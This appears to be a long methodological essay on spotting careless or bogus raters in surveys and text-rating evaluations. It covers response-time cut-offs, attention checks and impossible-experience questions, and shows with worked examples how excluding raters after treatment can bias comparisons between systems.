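Suppose 4 of the 20 raters on a panel (20%) are careless. If the page-time model worked as well on this panel as it did on the questionnaire, it would catch about 2 of the 4 careless raters (0.56 × 4), but it would also remove about 5 of the 16 attentive ones (0.29 × 16). The panel would shrink to about 13 raters, and the careless share would fall only from 20% to 13%.

The last column of the table below shows how many fully attentive raters would detect a difference as well as the remaining panel does. It is calculated with the dilution formula, in which N remaining raters, a share c of them careless, are equivalent to N(1 − c)² attentive raters, provided that careless and attentive raters' ratings vary equally.

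| Filter | Careless raters caught | Careless raters missed | Attentive raters removed | Worth in attentive raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Eight absurd statements | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 15.0 |
| Eight instructed-response items | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 14.1 |
| Three absurd statements | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 13.3 |
| Six identical answers in a row | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Page times | 2.2 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |

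The last two filters make the panel worse, and screening with three absurd statements barely helps. If only 2 of the 20 raters were careless, close to the 11% rate that Ertuna and colleagues found in a classroom, the page-time model would remove nearly five attentive raters for each careless one.

These counts are averages, and the results for a single panel can be much better or worse. Even a check with 95% specificity has a 56% chance of removing at least one of the 16 attentive raters. A check using three absurd statements would catch none of the four careless raters about 8% of the time.

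### The speed at which answers stop making sense

Experiments like these test a cut-off, but researchers still have to choose one. They can look in their own data for the answering speed beyond which people's answers no longer make sense together. Portillo-Van Diest, Mortier and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, did this with 782 students in Spain, who filled in a survey on their phones four times a day for two weeks. Each survey included 12 statements about how they felt at that moment, rated from 1 to 7.

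Someone who feels anxious is unlikely to feel relaxed at the same time, so high scores for anxiety should go with low scores for relaxation. The researchers set a series of time limits and checked whether this negative correlation held among the reports faster than each limit. Among reports completed at one second per question or less, the correlation was close to zero (r = −0.04). They concluded that reports this fast were probably careless.

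The method needs a lot of data because very fast answers can be rare. The median was 3.9 seconds per question, and only 44 of the 33,626 reports took one second or less. With 44 reports, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.26, so some of the fastest answers may still have made sense.

The result also doesn't show that slower answers were careful. If half of the answers at a given speed were careless and half were careful, the correlation would be roughly half its normal strength but would not vanish. The method therefore finds the speed at which almost everyone is careless and misses careless people who answer a little more slowly.

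The researchers tried the same approach on straight-lining but didn't use the cutoff it gave. The correlation between "anxious" and "relaxed" flattened once the standard deviation of a person's 12 answers fell to 1 or less. However, 10.1% of all reports met that cutoff and most looked plausible, so the researchers flagged only reports in which all the answers were identical. Together with the time rule, this flagged 291 reports (0.86%), half of them from eight students.

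For text ratings, a team could check at each speed whether raters' scores still correlate with other people's scores for the same texts. But 20 raters scoring 20 texts each produce only 400 ratings. At the rate in the student study, two such panels would together produce one rating fast enough to examine. If four of the raters rushed everything, there would be 80 fast ratings, but from only four people. The method also fails if careful raters disagree, because scores then wouldn't correlate even at slower speeds.

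### Separating two sets of response times

Researchers can also treat the times as a mixture of two overlapping groups, attentive and careless, and estimate both at once. Suppose a share c of all answers is careless, and a certain speed is k times as common among careless answers as among attentive ones. The chance that an answer given at that speed is careless is then

ck / (ck + 1 − c)

If 10% of answers are careless and a given answering speed is ten times as common among them as among careful answers, an answer at that speed has a 53% chance (1 / 1.9) of being careless. If the speed is only twice as common, the chance is 18%. A team that wants a single cut-off can set it at the speed where the chance passes 50%.

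It is hard to estimate c and k without knowing who was careless. Ulitzsch and colleagues developed a model that does this using assumptions about each group. They assume that attentive people's response times depend on the person and the question, and that their answers reflect their opinions. They also assume that careless people respond faster on average, and that their times and answers follow the same pattern whatever the question. The model gives each answer a probability of being careless, so it needs no fixed cut-off.

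Ulitzsch and colleagues tried the model on 2,847 German pupils answering 12 questions about the environment and science in PISA 2015, an international school study. The typical careless answer took an estimated 2.1 seconds, while the median for all answers was 2.5 seconds. The times overlapped too much to separate careless from careful answers reliably, so the model also had to use the answers themselves. Even then, it gave no stable solution until the researchers removed 29 response times of more than 90 seconds, which were 0.08% of the total.

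The estimates also depended on how the researchers measured time. The model's estimate of the careless share was 6.3% with a separate time for each question and 8.3% with the total time on each page. When they left out the time before the first answer, it rose to 13.0%. In a simulation where 5% of answers were careless, a simplified version of the model that used page times gave an estimate of 9.4%.

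With fixed cut-offs, the number of pupils flagged depended even more on the threshold chosen. A minimum of one second per question flagged 64 pupils, and a minimum of two seconds flagged 401. After the researchers added checks for straight-lining and unusual answers, the stricter set of rules classed 22.8% of pupils as careless, compared with 9.9% for the more lenient set.

A panel of 20 is far too small for this method. The model would have to estimate a speed for each rater, a typical time for each text and the spread of both groups, and its estimates of careless times would be based on perhaps four people. It would still produce a result, but the two groups might be fast and slow readers, or native and second-language speakers, rather than attentive and careless raters.

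Setting a cut-off from people known to be careful needs a large sample too. With 16 attentive raters, 5% is 0.8 of a person, so a cut-off meant to flag 5% of them depends entirely on the fastest one. Goldammer and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to flag only 1% of careful people, because each comparison had about 120 sets of careful answers and the cut-off depended on one or two of them. In the first experiment, one set of signals caught 58% of partly careless people at the 5% limit and 11% at the 1% limit.

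### From questionnaire items to texts

None of these cut-offs in seconds apply directly to text rating. A questionnaire item is usually one line. An average reader takes about 2.3 seconds to read ten words and about 69 seconds to read a 300-word story. Someone who reads neither the item nor the story can answer either in a second or two, so response time should distinguish readers from non-readers better for stories than for questionnaire items. It will be less useful for detecting people who skim.

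Texts also differ in length and difficulty, so a rating time means little unless it is compared with the normal time for that text. The PISA researchers could estimate the normal time for each question from thousands of pupils. A typical text evaluation has only three ratings per text, one of which may be careless, and that is too few for a reliable estimate. A reading-speed cut-off adjusts for length but not for difficulty.

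The consistency measures that worked well on questionnaires have no ready equivalent for text ratings, because they depend on asking about the same trait many times in different words, and a rater usually scores each quality of a text once. The nearest substitute is to show some texts twice. Comparing each person's answers with everyone else's also worked well in Goldammer's experiments, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.94 for detecting people who were careless throughout. But the researchers knew who was careful and used those people to define a normal pattern, whereas a team with real raters has to include the careless ones in its average.

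A rating task could use absurd statements unchanged, but a rater could pass them without reading any of the texts. Adding eight control items to a study of 20 texts would increase the work by 40%. Goldammer and colleagues warn that too many checks can annoy people and make them more careless.

The weakness of average times probably also applies to rating texts, because raters can tire and start to rush too. Recording a time for every text and placing control items both early and late in the task would help catch those who do.

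A pilot study in which some people are asked to rate texts carelessly may not produce a good filter. Schroeders and colleagues were sceptical of such pilots for questionnaires, because a model trained on one set of questions does not work on another and because they expect real carelessness to be harder to detect than carelessness acted out on request.

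## Opinion polls: what removing fast or trapped respondents changes

Opinion polls often have thousands of respondents, enough for researchers to measure how much a result changes when they remove people who answered too fast or failed an attention check.

### Fast answers in election surveys

In *Exploring the effects of removing "too fast" responses and respondents*, Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015) removed overly fast responses and respondents from nine online surveys. They tried several definitions of "too fast", which are listed in *Web Survey Paradata on Response Time Outliers*, a review of such methods by Matjašič, Vehovar and Lozar Manfreda (2018). Some cut-offs were 30%, 40% or 50% below the median time for a page, which would be 7, 6 or 5 seconds for a median of 10 seconds. Another was a reading speed of 7.5 words a second, or 450 words a minute.

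The researchers removed whole respondents in some analyses and individual answers in others. Removing whole respondents makes sense if some people rush through the whole survey, but Greszki and colleagues found that the same person's speed varied considerably within a survey.

Neither approach changed the distribution of answers to a question. The researchers also fitted models that used some answers to explain others. The coefficients, which measure how strongly one answer depends on another, moved by about one standard error on average and rarely by more than two. Greszki and colleagues concluded that fast answers mainly add random noise.

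An earlier chapter by the same researchers, *The Impact of Speeding on Data Quality* (2014), gives detailed figures for a German survey of 1,153 people and an American one of about 1,600. The German survey asked people shortly before the 2009 election whether they would vote:

| Cut-off | Answers removed | Share who would "definitely" or "probably" vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.5% |
| 50% faster than the page median | 19% | 92.2% |
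| 40% faster | 24% | 92.6% |
| 30% faster | 34% | 92.8% |

Removing a third of the answers raised the share of "definitely" or "probably" answers by only 1.3 points. The totals imply that about 89% of the removed answers were one of those two. Someone choosing at random among the five options would have picked one of them 40% of the time, so most of the fast answers were not random clicks. Some people may have clicked the top option without reading, but others probably knew they would vote and needed little time to answer.

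The chapter also shows that removing fast answers excludes more people when an analysis needs several answers from each person. One model used the voting question and five others, so it included only people who had answered all six at a normal speed. With the 30% cut-off, the model lost 54% of its respondents (from 1,077 to 491), compared with 34% for the voting question alone. If the same people had been fast on every page, the model would have lost little more than 34%.

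Removing so many people changed whether some findings were statistically significant. Interest in the campaign significantly predicted an intention to vote when everyone was included, but not with any of the three cut-offs. In a model of people's views on Angela Merkel's economic ideas, political ideology became significant with the 40% and 30% cut-offs but not with the 50% one. The changes in the coefficients were not significant, so they may be due to chance. Still, a researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could have reported either result.

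The cut-offs removed young people more often than older people. In the German survey, the 50% cut-off flagged 12.1% of answers from people under 30 and 2.3% from people aged 60 or over. Comparing people only with their own age group narrowed the difference, with 8.6% and 5.7% flagged. Rettig and Blom (2024), who studied whether members of an online panel read a text closely, also warn that removing inattentive people is likely to bias the sample.

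Speed is also an uncertain sign of poor answers. Of the 13 papers that tested this in the review by Matjašič and colleagues, eight found some link. Seven of those eight timed single questions or pages, whereas three of the five that found no link timed the whole questionnaire. This fits the experiments with deliberately careless people, in which screening by average time often missed those who rushed only the end.

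### Bogus respondents who take their time

In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, looked for respondents whose answers could not be trusted. They collected 62,639 interviews in 2019 from six sources. Three were opt-in panels, which people choose to join to earn rewards, and one was a crowdsourcing website similar to Mechanical Turk. The other two were panels that recruited members at randomly chosen home addresses.

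The researchers classed respondents as bogus if they did any of four things: repeatedly gave written answers that did not match the question, took the survey more than once, reported living outside the US, or approved of everything. Approving of everything meant giving favourable answers to all seven questions in a set that covered topics including Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and the Obamacare health care law. By this definition, 7% of the crowdsourced respondents were bogus, compared with 4% to 6% in the opt-in panels and 1% in the panels recruited by address.

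The speed check flagged people who finished in under three minutes, when the median was seven. It caught 1.5% of all respondents. The attention check told people to choose "Silver", and 1.4% chose something else. Most bogus respondents passed both:

| Bogus behaviour | Passed the speed check | Passed the attention check | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the survey more than once | 97% | 96% | 94% |
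| Approved of everything | 93% | 93% | 88% |
| Gave several answers that did not match the question | 85% | 81% | 71% |
| Reported living outside the US | 75% | 64% | 52% |
| Any of the four | 87% | 84% | 76% |

The totals imply that about a third of the people the speed check flagged were bogus, compared with 4% of all respondents. Raising the limit to four minutes would have flagged 5.6% of all respondents but still missed 75% of the bogus ones. Only about 12% of the additional people flagged would have been bogus.

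In the crowdsourced sample, bogus respondents were slower than the others, taking a median of 701 seconds compared with 489. Some searched the web for answers to copy. When asked what elected leaders in Washington should get done in the next few years, 117 people pasted in text from biographies of George Washington. Of the respondents the researchers caught copying, 97% came from the crowdsourced sample.

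Poor English probably slowed some of them too. About 5% of the crowdsourced respondents had an internet address outside the US. Kennedy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which workers who hid their location took nearly twice as long as others. That study suggested that these workers had trouble reading English and were doing several tasks at once.

Pew had only total times for the crowdsourced sample, and these may include long waits, as they did for the story raters on Mechanical Turk. Whatever the causes, the speed and attention checks together removed only 7% of the bogus respondents in that sample, compared with an average of 29% in the other five.

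### Why removing speeders changes so little

Respondents who fail ordinary checks tend to answer like everyone else. Among Pew's respondents who answered too quickly, skipped questions or failed the attention check, between 51% and 58% approved of Obamacare, compared with 56% of all respondents. Among the bogus respondents, 84% approved of Obamacare and 78% approved of Trump.

The stable results that Greszki and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that a survey has no bad answers. Removing people whose answers resemble the rest of the sample cannot change an average much, and a rule based on response time may miss the people who do distort it.

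Removing the bogus respondents changed some results. In the crowdsourced sample, Trump's approval fell from 35% to 31%, and the share with a favourable view of Putin fell from 16% to 11%. Bogus respondents made up only 7% of that sample, so roughly four in five of them must have rated Putin favourably to make a five-point difference. Results changed less on questions without an obviously positive answer. For example, the share who trusted Republicans more than Democrats on the economy stayed the same in two of the opt-in panels.

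A check for identical answers would miss many of the people who approved of everything. Pew Research Center reports that 45% of them described their view of Putin as "very favorable" and 55% as "mostly favorable".

Respondents who say yes to everything do the most damage when the true share is small. If a share c of respondents is bogus, a share p of them says yes, and a share t of sincere respondents says yes, the poll's result is

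(1 − c)t + cp

Suppose that 3% of sincere people hold some extreme belief, and that 15% of respondents are bogus and say yes 80% of the time. The poll would then show 14.6%, nearly five times the true figure. If the true figure were 60%, the same bogus respondents would raise the result only to 63%.

A well-known December 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes the poll as almost certainly wrong and cites Pew's work on bogus respondents in opt-in polls. The same problem arises in a text evaluation if raters answer a yes-or-no question about something rare, such as whether a reply contains a threat.

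Repeating a study doesn't necessarily expose such errors. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reanalyzes an experiment in which people with postgraduate degrees seemed the most inclined to agree with any statement. A preregistered replication on the same survey platform gave nearly the same result. The effect disappeared in a larger and better panel, and the researchers attributed the earlier results to inattentive and fraudulent answers.

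### Asking about impossible experiences

Pew later tested three filters to catch more of these people. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) used a survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024, shortly after the US presidential election.

For the first filter, respondents answered four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. The questions were whether they used Fizzypress, an invented social media platform; had received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920; had visited the International Space Station; and had served on a rare class of icebreaker. The share who said yes ranged from 6% for Fizzypress to 10% for the space station, and 18% of respondents said yes at least once.

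People who click at random would rarely pass all four questions, but anyone who clicks "no" every time would pass. A few honest people might also fail the railway question, because a different agency, the Railroad Retirement Board, pays benefits to retired railway workers.

The second filter was an automated prescreening service that asked a few questions before the survey and checked each person's device and location. Forty-eight percent of respondents failed at least one check, most often because of a poor written answer. Pew let them take the survey anyway so it could compare results with and without them.

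The third filter kept only respondents who matched a record in a voter file, a commercial database of registered voters. About half of the respondents (49%) agreed to give their name and address, and 73% of those matched a record. The filter removed everyone else, 64% of the sample.

Mercer could not count the bogus respondents directly, so he compared several signs of poor data:

| Measure | No filter | Impossible experiences | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
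|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average effect of listing an option first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

The drop from 7% to 1% exaggerates how well the impossible questions work, because they remove people for saying yes, so the people who remain will say yes less often. The prescreening service has a similar advantage on written answers because it includes a written question.

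The effect of option order is a fairer test of the two filters, since neither removes people for being influenced by it. Attentive people should give much the same answers whichever option comes first, but inattentive people tend to choose from the top of the list. On whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay, 43% chose "should not" when it came first and 34% when it came second. Filtering with the impossible questions reduced this gap from 9 points to 4, and prescreening reduced it to 5.

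The impossible questions therefore did about as well as prescreening while removing far fewer people, leaving 9,151 respondents instead of 5,745. Prescreening may have caught some bad respondents that the questions missed, but many of the others it removed were probably answering sincerely.

### A filter that kept the wrong people

Voter-file matching made the data worse because it removed mostly valid respondents. Among people who refused to give their name and address, 3% said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. The figure was also 12% among those who matched a record, so matching itself seems to have removed few yes-sayers. Mercer notes that some bogus respondents gave details accurate enough to match, though the details may have been someone else's.

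Honest people can have good reasons to refuse an identity check, such as privacy, and someone who isn't registered to vote may have no record to match. The check can therefore favour people who will provide whatever the researcher asks for, including false information.

The vote figures show why it is risky to judge a filter by whether it brings a result closer to the truth. Donald Trump won the election with about 50% of the vote to Kamala Harris's 48%. The unfiltered survey was close, with the two tied at 48%. Harris led by 3 points after filtering with the impossible questions, by 6 with prescreening and by 7 with voter-file matching.

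Mercer's explanation is that the sample contained too many sincere Harris supporters, and that bogus respondents had offset this error by claiming to have voted for Trump, so removing them exposed it. People who said yes to ten or more questions favoured Trump by 30 points. They may have just named the winner, since similar respondents in an earlier Pew study of the 2020 election favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points.

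The same thing can happen when researchers judge a filter for text raters by whether the better system wins afterwards. If the panel has some other bias, a good filter can move the result in the wrong direction.

### Wanting to finish and wanting to qualify

Gallup, another polling organisation, defines careless responding broadly, to include "random, dishonest or inattentive answers". But careless and dishonest respondents have different motives, so different checks catch them.

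Careless respondents save time by not reading, but dishonest ones may read closely to work out which answers will qualify them for the survey and its payment. Many surveys begin by asking which products people use or which benefits they receive, and reject those who don't fit, so people who want to be paid have a reason to say yes. Mercer placed the questions about Fizzypress and the railway agency early in the survey so that they would resemble these screening questions.

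How much a cheater can earn also depends on how often they can take surveys. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* explains that people can create several accounts on opt-in panels and take dozens or even hundreds of surveys a day. Members of Pew's own panel take fewer than two a month and earn an average of $11 per survey, so cheating would earn them about $22 a month.

In a paid rating task, carelessness is probably more common than lying once the rating has begun. A rater usually earns the same for giving a story a 2 as for giving it a 4, so lying about the score brings no reward, while skipping the text saves time. The failure rates also suggest this, since the checks that Juzek and Ward hid in scientific abstracts caught a far larger share of people than Pew's short question did. Instructions are easier to miss in a long text, but raters who skip long texts are the ones such a check should catch.

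Dishonesty is more likely when people sign up for the study, especially if it pays well and admits only native English speakers, nurses or professional writers. Someone who lies about their English may try hard and spend two minutes on every story, enough to pass any minimum time, yet misunderstand much of what they read. Control items are more likely than a minimum time to catch this person, because passing them requires understanding the text.

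Researchers can also make it harder to lie about being eligible for a study. An advertisement for nurses, for example, reveals which occupation to claim. The team could instead ask everyone to choose their occupation from a long list, then give those who choose nursing a list of professional certificates, including one that does not exist, and ask which they hold.

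## How excluding raters can bias a comparison

An attention check can measure something other than attention. In a survey experiment reported in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (Varaine, 2022), people read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then answered which of the two it had described. Researchers call this question a manipulation check because it tests whether people noticed the part of the text that differed between the groups.

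The answers reflected what people already believed about the economy, so dropping everyone who answered wrongly mixed the effect of the story with the effect of those beliefs. The results then supported a hypothesis that is probably false.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people read each story, and half of each group are pessimists about the economy. People pass the check 80% of the time if the story matches their view and 50% of the time if it doesn't. In each group, 65 people pass, but pessimists make up 40 of the 65 who read about decline and only 25 of the 65 who read about prosperity. After the others are excluded, any opinion more common among pessimists will look like an effect of the news, even if the stories changed nobody's mind.

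Something similar may have happened in *Implicit theories shape responses to social-evaluative threat*. Participants read an article presenting personal qualities as either fixed or changeable, then had to pick the correct summary. Of the 23 who picked the wrong one, 18 had read that qualities are fixed. The researchers were not surprised, because most people lean towards believing that qualities can change. They also concluded from reading times that those who failed had rushed, and dropped all 23. Both explanations may be partly right, but if prior beliefs affected who failed, the participants left in the two groups no longer had the same mix of prior beliefs.

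### How a filter undoes random assignment

Random assignment makes groups of raters alike on average in every trait, even unmeasured ones such as how harshly they score. Any later difference between the groups must then come from what they read or from chance. A filter keeps the groups alike if it would remove the same people whichever text they had read. If the text affects who fails the filter, it can remove different sorts of people from each group.

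Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped participants for failing a check given after the treatment. They prove that this can bias a comparison even when failure rates are equal across conditions. In their own experiment, 6.4% of participants failed in one condition and 7.5% in another, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the first and 63.7% in the second.

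That experiment repeated a study of whether Americans would support a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory. Participants read that a nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and that a conventional one had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance. They then had to say whether nuclear weapons would be equally, moderately more or much more effective. The original study dropped those who answered incorrectly, and its results showed support for a nuclear strike rising steadily as conventional weapons became less effective.

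When Aronow and colleagues kept everyone, support was practically the same at 70% as at 45%. Some people had failed because they saw the drop to 70% as large, so they may well have read the text and judged it differently from the researchers. Exclusion had weakened the original study's main conclusion, that many Americans have no firm objection to using nuclear weapons, whereas in Varaine's case it strengthened a doubtful conclusion.

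In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals. About a quarter had dropped participants or observations based on something the treatment could have affected. They also ran an experiment to show how large the error can be. Participants read about Allison Eid, a Colorado Supreme Court judge, and half also learned that Donald Trump had listed her as a possible US Supreme Court nominee. Learning this lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

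The team then deliberately analysed the data the wrong way, by splitting participants according to how close they thought Eid's politics were to their own. Mentioning Trump seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among the 504 who felt close to her and to lower it by 0.46 among the 674 others. The split was misleading because mentioning Trump made Eid seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her were more conservative in the group that read about Trump than in the other group.

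Excluding people whose behaviour looks irrational can also bias a comparison. Montgomery and colleagues reanalysed data from a laboratory game in which one player could fine others for not contributing to a shared pot. The original researchers had left out groups in which this player fined someone who had contributed. When Montgomery and colleagues included every group, two of the four effects they compared were smaller, one was larger and one changed sign. Removing raters for contradictory or unusual scores carries the same risk if one system's texts are harder to judge.

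### An example with no true difference

Suppose a team compares two systems that write equally good stories. Each system has its own panel of 100 raters, assigned at random. Half of each panel are lenient and give every story a 4, and half are strict and give every story a 2. If everyone read carefully, both systems would average 3.0.

System A's stories make 10% of each type skim. System B's are duller, although no worse by the raters' standards, and they make 10% of the lenient raters and 40% of the strict ones skim. A perfect filter then removes everyone who skimmed:

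| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient raters left | 45 | 45 |
| Strict raters left | 45 | 30 |
| Average score | 3.0 | 3.2 |

System B now leads by 0.2 points because its text led more of its harshest raters to stop paying attention, and they were excluded. The filter classified every rater correctly, so a more accurate filter would not remove this bias.

Recruiting more raters would not remove the bias either. With about 100 raters per system, a lead of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 per system, the same lead would be about four times its standard error, and the team would report a highly significant difference where none exists.

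An even larger error can go unnoticed when exclusion rates are equal. If System A instead made 40% of the lenient raters and 10% of the strict ones skim, each panel would lose 25 people, but the averages would be 2.8 and 3.2. Montgomery and colleagues also warn against relying on a significance test to show that a filter affects the groups alike, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.

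Preregistering the exclusion rule does not remove this bias, because the rule still excludes more of the strict raters from System B's panel.

### Where the bias enters in three designs

Many text evaluations have the same people rate every system, which changes how exclusion can mislead.

| Design | How exclusion can mislead | Whom the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters for each system | Each panel loses different sorts of people | Two different groups, each made up of people who read one system's texts |
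| Same raters, whole raters removed | People who dislike one system may skim it and drop out of the study | People who read both systems' texts |
| Same raters, single fast ratings removed | Each system loses ratings from different people and of different texts | A different mix of raters and texts for each system |

The example above uses **different raters for each system**, as did Karpinska and colleagues' main experiments. In those experiments, the 40-second rule could affect each panel differently because careful readers took longer over incoherent stories.

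If 100 people rate both systems and the team removes all ratings from anyone who skimmed either system's text, both averages come from the same people. In the example, each remaining rater, lenient or strict, still gives both systems the same score, so the false lead disappears. Both averages may still be too high if the team removed more strict raters than lenient ones.

A false lead can still appear if people skim a system's texts because they dislike them. Suppose 50 raters would score System A one point higher and the other 50 would score System B one point higher, so the systems are tied. If 40% of those who prefer A skim B's texts, and 10% of those who prefer B skim A's, excluding the skimmers leaves 30 people who prefer A and 45 who prefer B. System B then leads by 0.2 points, which is correct for the 75 people who read everything but not for the original panel.

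Raters who pass attention checks may also differ from those who fail in ways other than attention. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compares 919 people who met all of a study's criteria with 33 who repeatedly failed attention checks. The two groups differed on 8 of 10 questionnaires, including those on anxiety, impulsivity and self-control. Some of these differences may only reflect careless answers, but others could be real, in which case excluding people would change the makeup of the sample.

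When the same raters score both systems, removing only individual fast ratings keeps more data but brings back the problem of separate panels. In the example, 90 ratings of System A and 75 of System B would remain, again averaging 3.0 and 3.2. The team can avoid this by comparing the systems only among raters who still have ratings for both.

The filter can also change how much each text counts. Suppose a system writes 80 good stories that deserve a 4 and 20 incoherent ones that deserve a 1, for an average of 3.4. Raters recognise many of the incoherent stories at a glance, so a minimum time removes half of the incoherent stories' ratings and raises the average to 3.67. Averaging the ratings within each story first, and then across stories, brings it back to 3.4, as long as every story keeps at least one rating.

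Each pairwise choice covers both systems, so a minimum-time rule can't remove more ratings from one than from the other, but it can still remove the easiest decisions. If 40 of 100 choices are obvious wins for System A and the other 60 split evenly, A wins 70% of the time. If the obvious choices are quick and the rule removes half of them, A wins 50 of the remaining 80, or 62.5%.

### Checks before the texts

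If raters take an attention check before they see either system's work, the system cannot affect who passes. Aronow and colleagues, Montgomery and colleagues, and Varaine all recommend checking attention at this point. The result then describes only people who pass such a check, but the comparison between systems is fair for them.

The usual time rules can bias a comparison because a rating time measures how a rater responded to the text being tested. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023) make the same point about timers in survey experiments in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, and they propose a substitute. Everyone first reads the same mock passage, which looks like part of the study but is unrelated to what the researchers are testing. On the next screen, people answer at least one factual question about the passage and can't go back to reread it. The survey assigns them to a group after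 they answer.

Most of the passages were about 140 words long and covered dry subjects such as the cost of same-day voter registration. Kane and colleagues tested them in five studies. The first four had between 603 and 1,040 people each, and the fifth had several thousand. They repeated published experiments and consistently found stronger effects among people who answered the questions well. These people also tended to spend longer on the later texts. Age and race were modestly related to performance, so removing people who did poorly would still slightly change the panel's mix of ages and races.

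A mock passage for text raters could be a short story that neither system wrote. Everyone would rate the story and answer a question about its plot before the team assigned them to a system. The team could also use each person's rating of the story as a rough measure of how strict they are.

An early check may make people more suspicious or careful. Montgomery and colleagues call for more research on how questions asked before an experiment affect later answers. Kane and colleagues tested this by leaving out the mock passage for some randomly chosen participants, and found no evidence that including it changed the experiments' results.

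An early check's larger weakness is that it can't catch someone who reads the first story carefully and skims the next twenty, and more raters may do this when a system's stories are dull. Later checks would catch them, but then the system's texts could affect who fails. A team can use later checks to report how attention differed between systems without removing anyone who fails them.

In *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of how TikTok affects Americans' views of China, the researchers plan to drop people who fail instructed-response items given before the treatment. If people then leave the study at different rates in different groups, the researchers will adjust for this and report how far the missing people could have changed the result.

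Rettig and Blom suggest shortening survey questions so that more people read them, instead of removing respondents who don't. A team comparing two systems could cut all the texts to the same length, but this may hide a weakness if one system's stories get much worse near the end.

### Keeping everyone

Aronow and colleagues recommend using the full-sample result as the main result. It compares everyone assigned to one text with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they read it, so random assignment still protects it from bias. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect.

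For text ratings, however, this effect is not quite the difference in quality, because it includes the scores of people who skimmed. In the example with lenient and strict raters, the result depends on what the skimmers do:

| What skimmers do | System A, everyone | System B, everyone | System B's false lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give their usual 4 or 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Pick from 1 to 5 at random | 3.0 | 3.15 | 0.15 |
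| Give a 4 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

Removing skimmers left a false lead of 0.2, but keeping them does more harm if they give everything a 4. The full sample correctly measures how the choice of system affects the scores raters enter, but here part of that effect comes from raters' boredom.

Keeping careless raters can also make unrelated scores look related. *Careless Responding* says that careless participants often produce or inflate apparent relationships in psychological research. If attentive raters give nearly every text a high score for both grammar and originality, and careless ones give 3s for both, the two scores will seem related across raters even if the attentive raters judge them independently.

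In practice, excluding people who fail attention checks often changes the results little. In *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025) combined 66 data collections covering 194,433 respondents, 40% of whom failed a check given after the experiment. Removing them raised the average effect from 0.05 to 0.06. The number of significant effects stayed at 57, because two effects became significant and two stopped being significant. Many of the people who failed had still paid some attention, since 22 effects were significant in the expected direction among them alone.

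With manipulation checks, effects were 0.08 larger among people who passed than among those who failed. The gap was 0.04 with simple instructed-response items, and there was none with instructions hidden in a long question. Lundmark and colleagues conclude that manipulation checks worked best, but some of the larger gap could be bias, because the treatment is most likely to affect this type of check, as in Varaine's experiment.

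A team can also report results both with and without the excluded raters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries about how to regulate AI, reports results for all respondents and for the 8,631 (about 61%) who passed a demanding check. The results were substantively the same, though those who passed had slightly stronger preferences. Such agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because both results could share an error. In the example, if skimmers choose at random, System B falsely leads by 0.15 with everyone included and by 0.2 after exclusion.

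### Calculating how wrong the result could be

Researchers who have already excluded people can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values the true difference could take. Aronow and colleagues' method considers only people who would pass the check whichever system they were assigned. Nobody can identify these people, because each rater saw only one system, but the failure rates limit how many raters in each panel could be people who would have failed with the other system.

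In the example, 10% of System A's raters and 25% of System B's failed. Some of the people who passed with A might have failed with B, and they could make up at most this share of A's remaining raters:

share failing with B / share passing with A = 0.25 / 0.90 = 28%

That is 25 of System A's 90 remaining raters. The team removes the 25 highest scores to get the lowest possible average, 2.6, and the 25 lowest scores to get the highest possible average, 3.4. For System B, the team removes 10 of the 75 raters in the same way and gets a range from 3.1 to 3.4. Among people who would read either system's stories, B could therefore be from about 0.3 points behind to 0.8 points ahead.

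This range includes the correct answer, 0, but is too wide to show which system is better. If the team can assume that everyone who reads B's dull stories would also have read A's, only A's panel needs trimming, and the range for B's lead narrows to between 0 and 0.4.

The ranges quickly become too wide to be useful as more people fail. With two systems and a failure rate of 50% in each panel, the calculation removes every remaining rater, so the true difference could be anything the scale allows. With more than two systems, the calculation for each panel adds up the failure rates of all the others. If four systems each lose 20% of their raters, the other three rates add up to 60%, and the calculation trims 75% of each remaining panel (0.6 / 0.8). In the nuclear strike experiment, the ranges for all the conditions overlapped, even though fewer than 8% of people failed in the two conditions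 with reported rates.

Bounds are still useful when few people fail. If 2% fail in each of two panels, the team trims only about 2% of the remaining scores. Even if the trimmed scores were all four points from the rest, the maximum on a five-point scale, each average would move by less than a tenth of a point.

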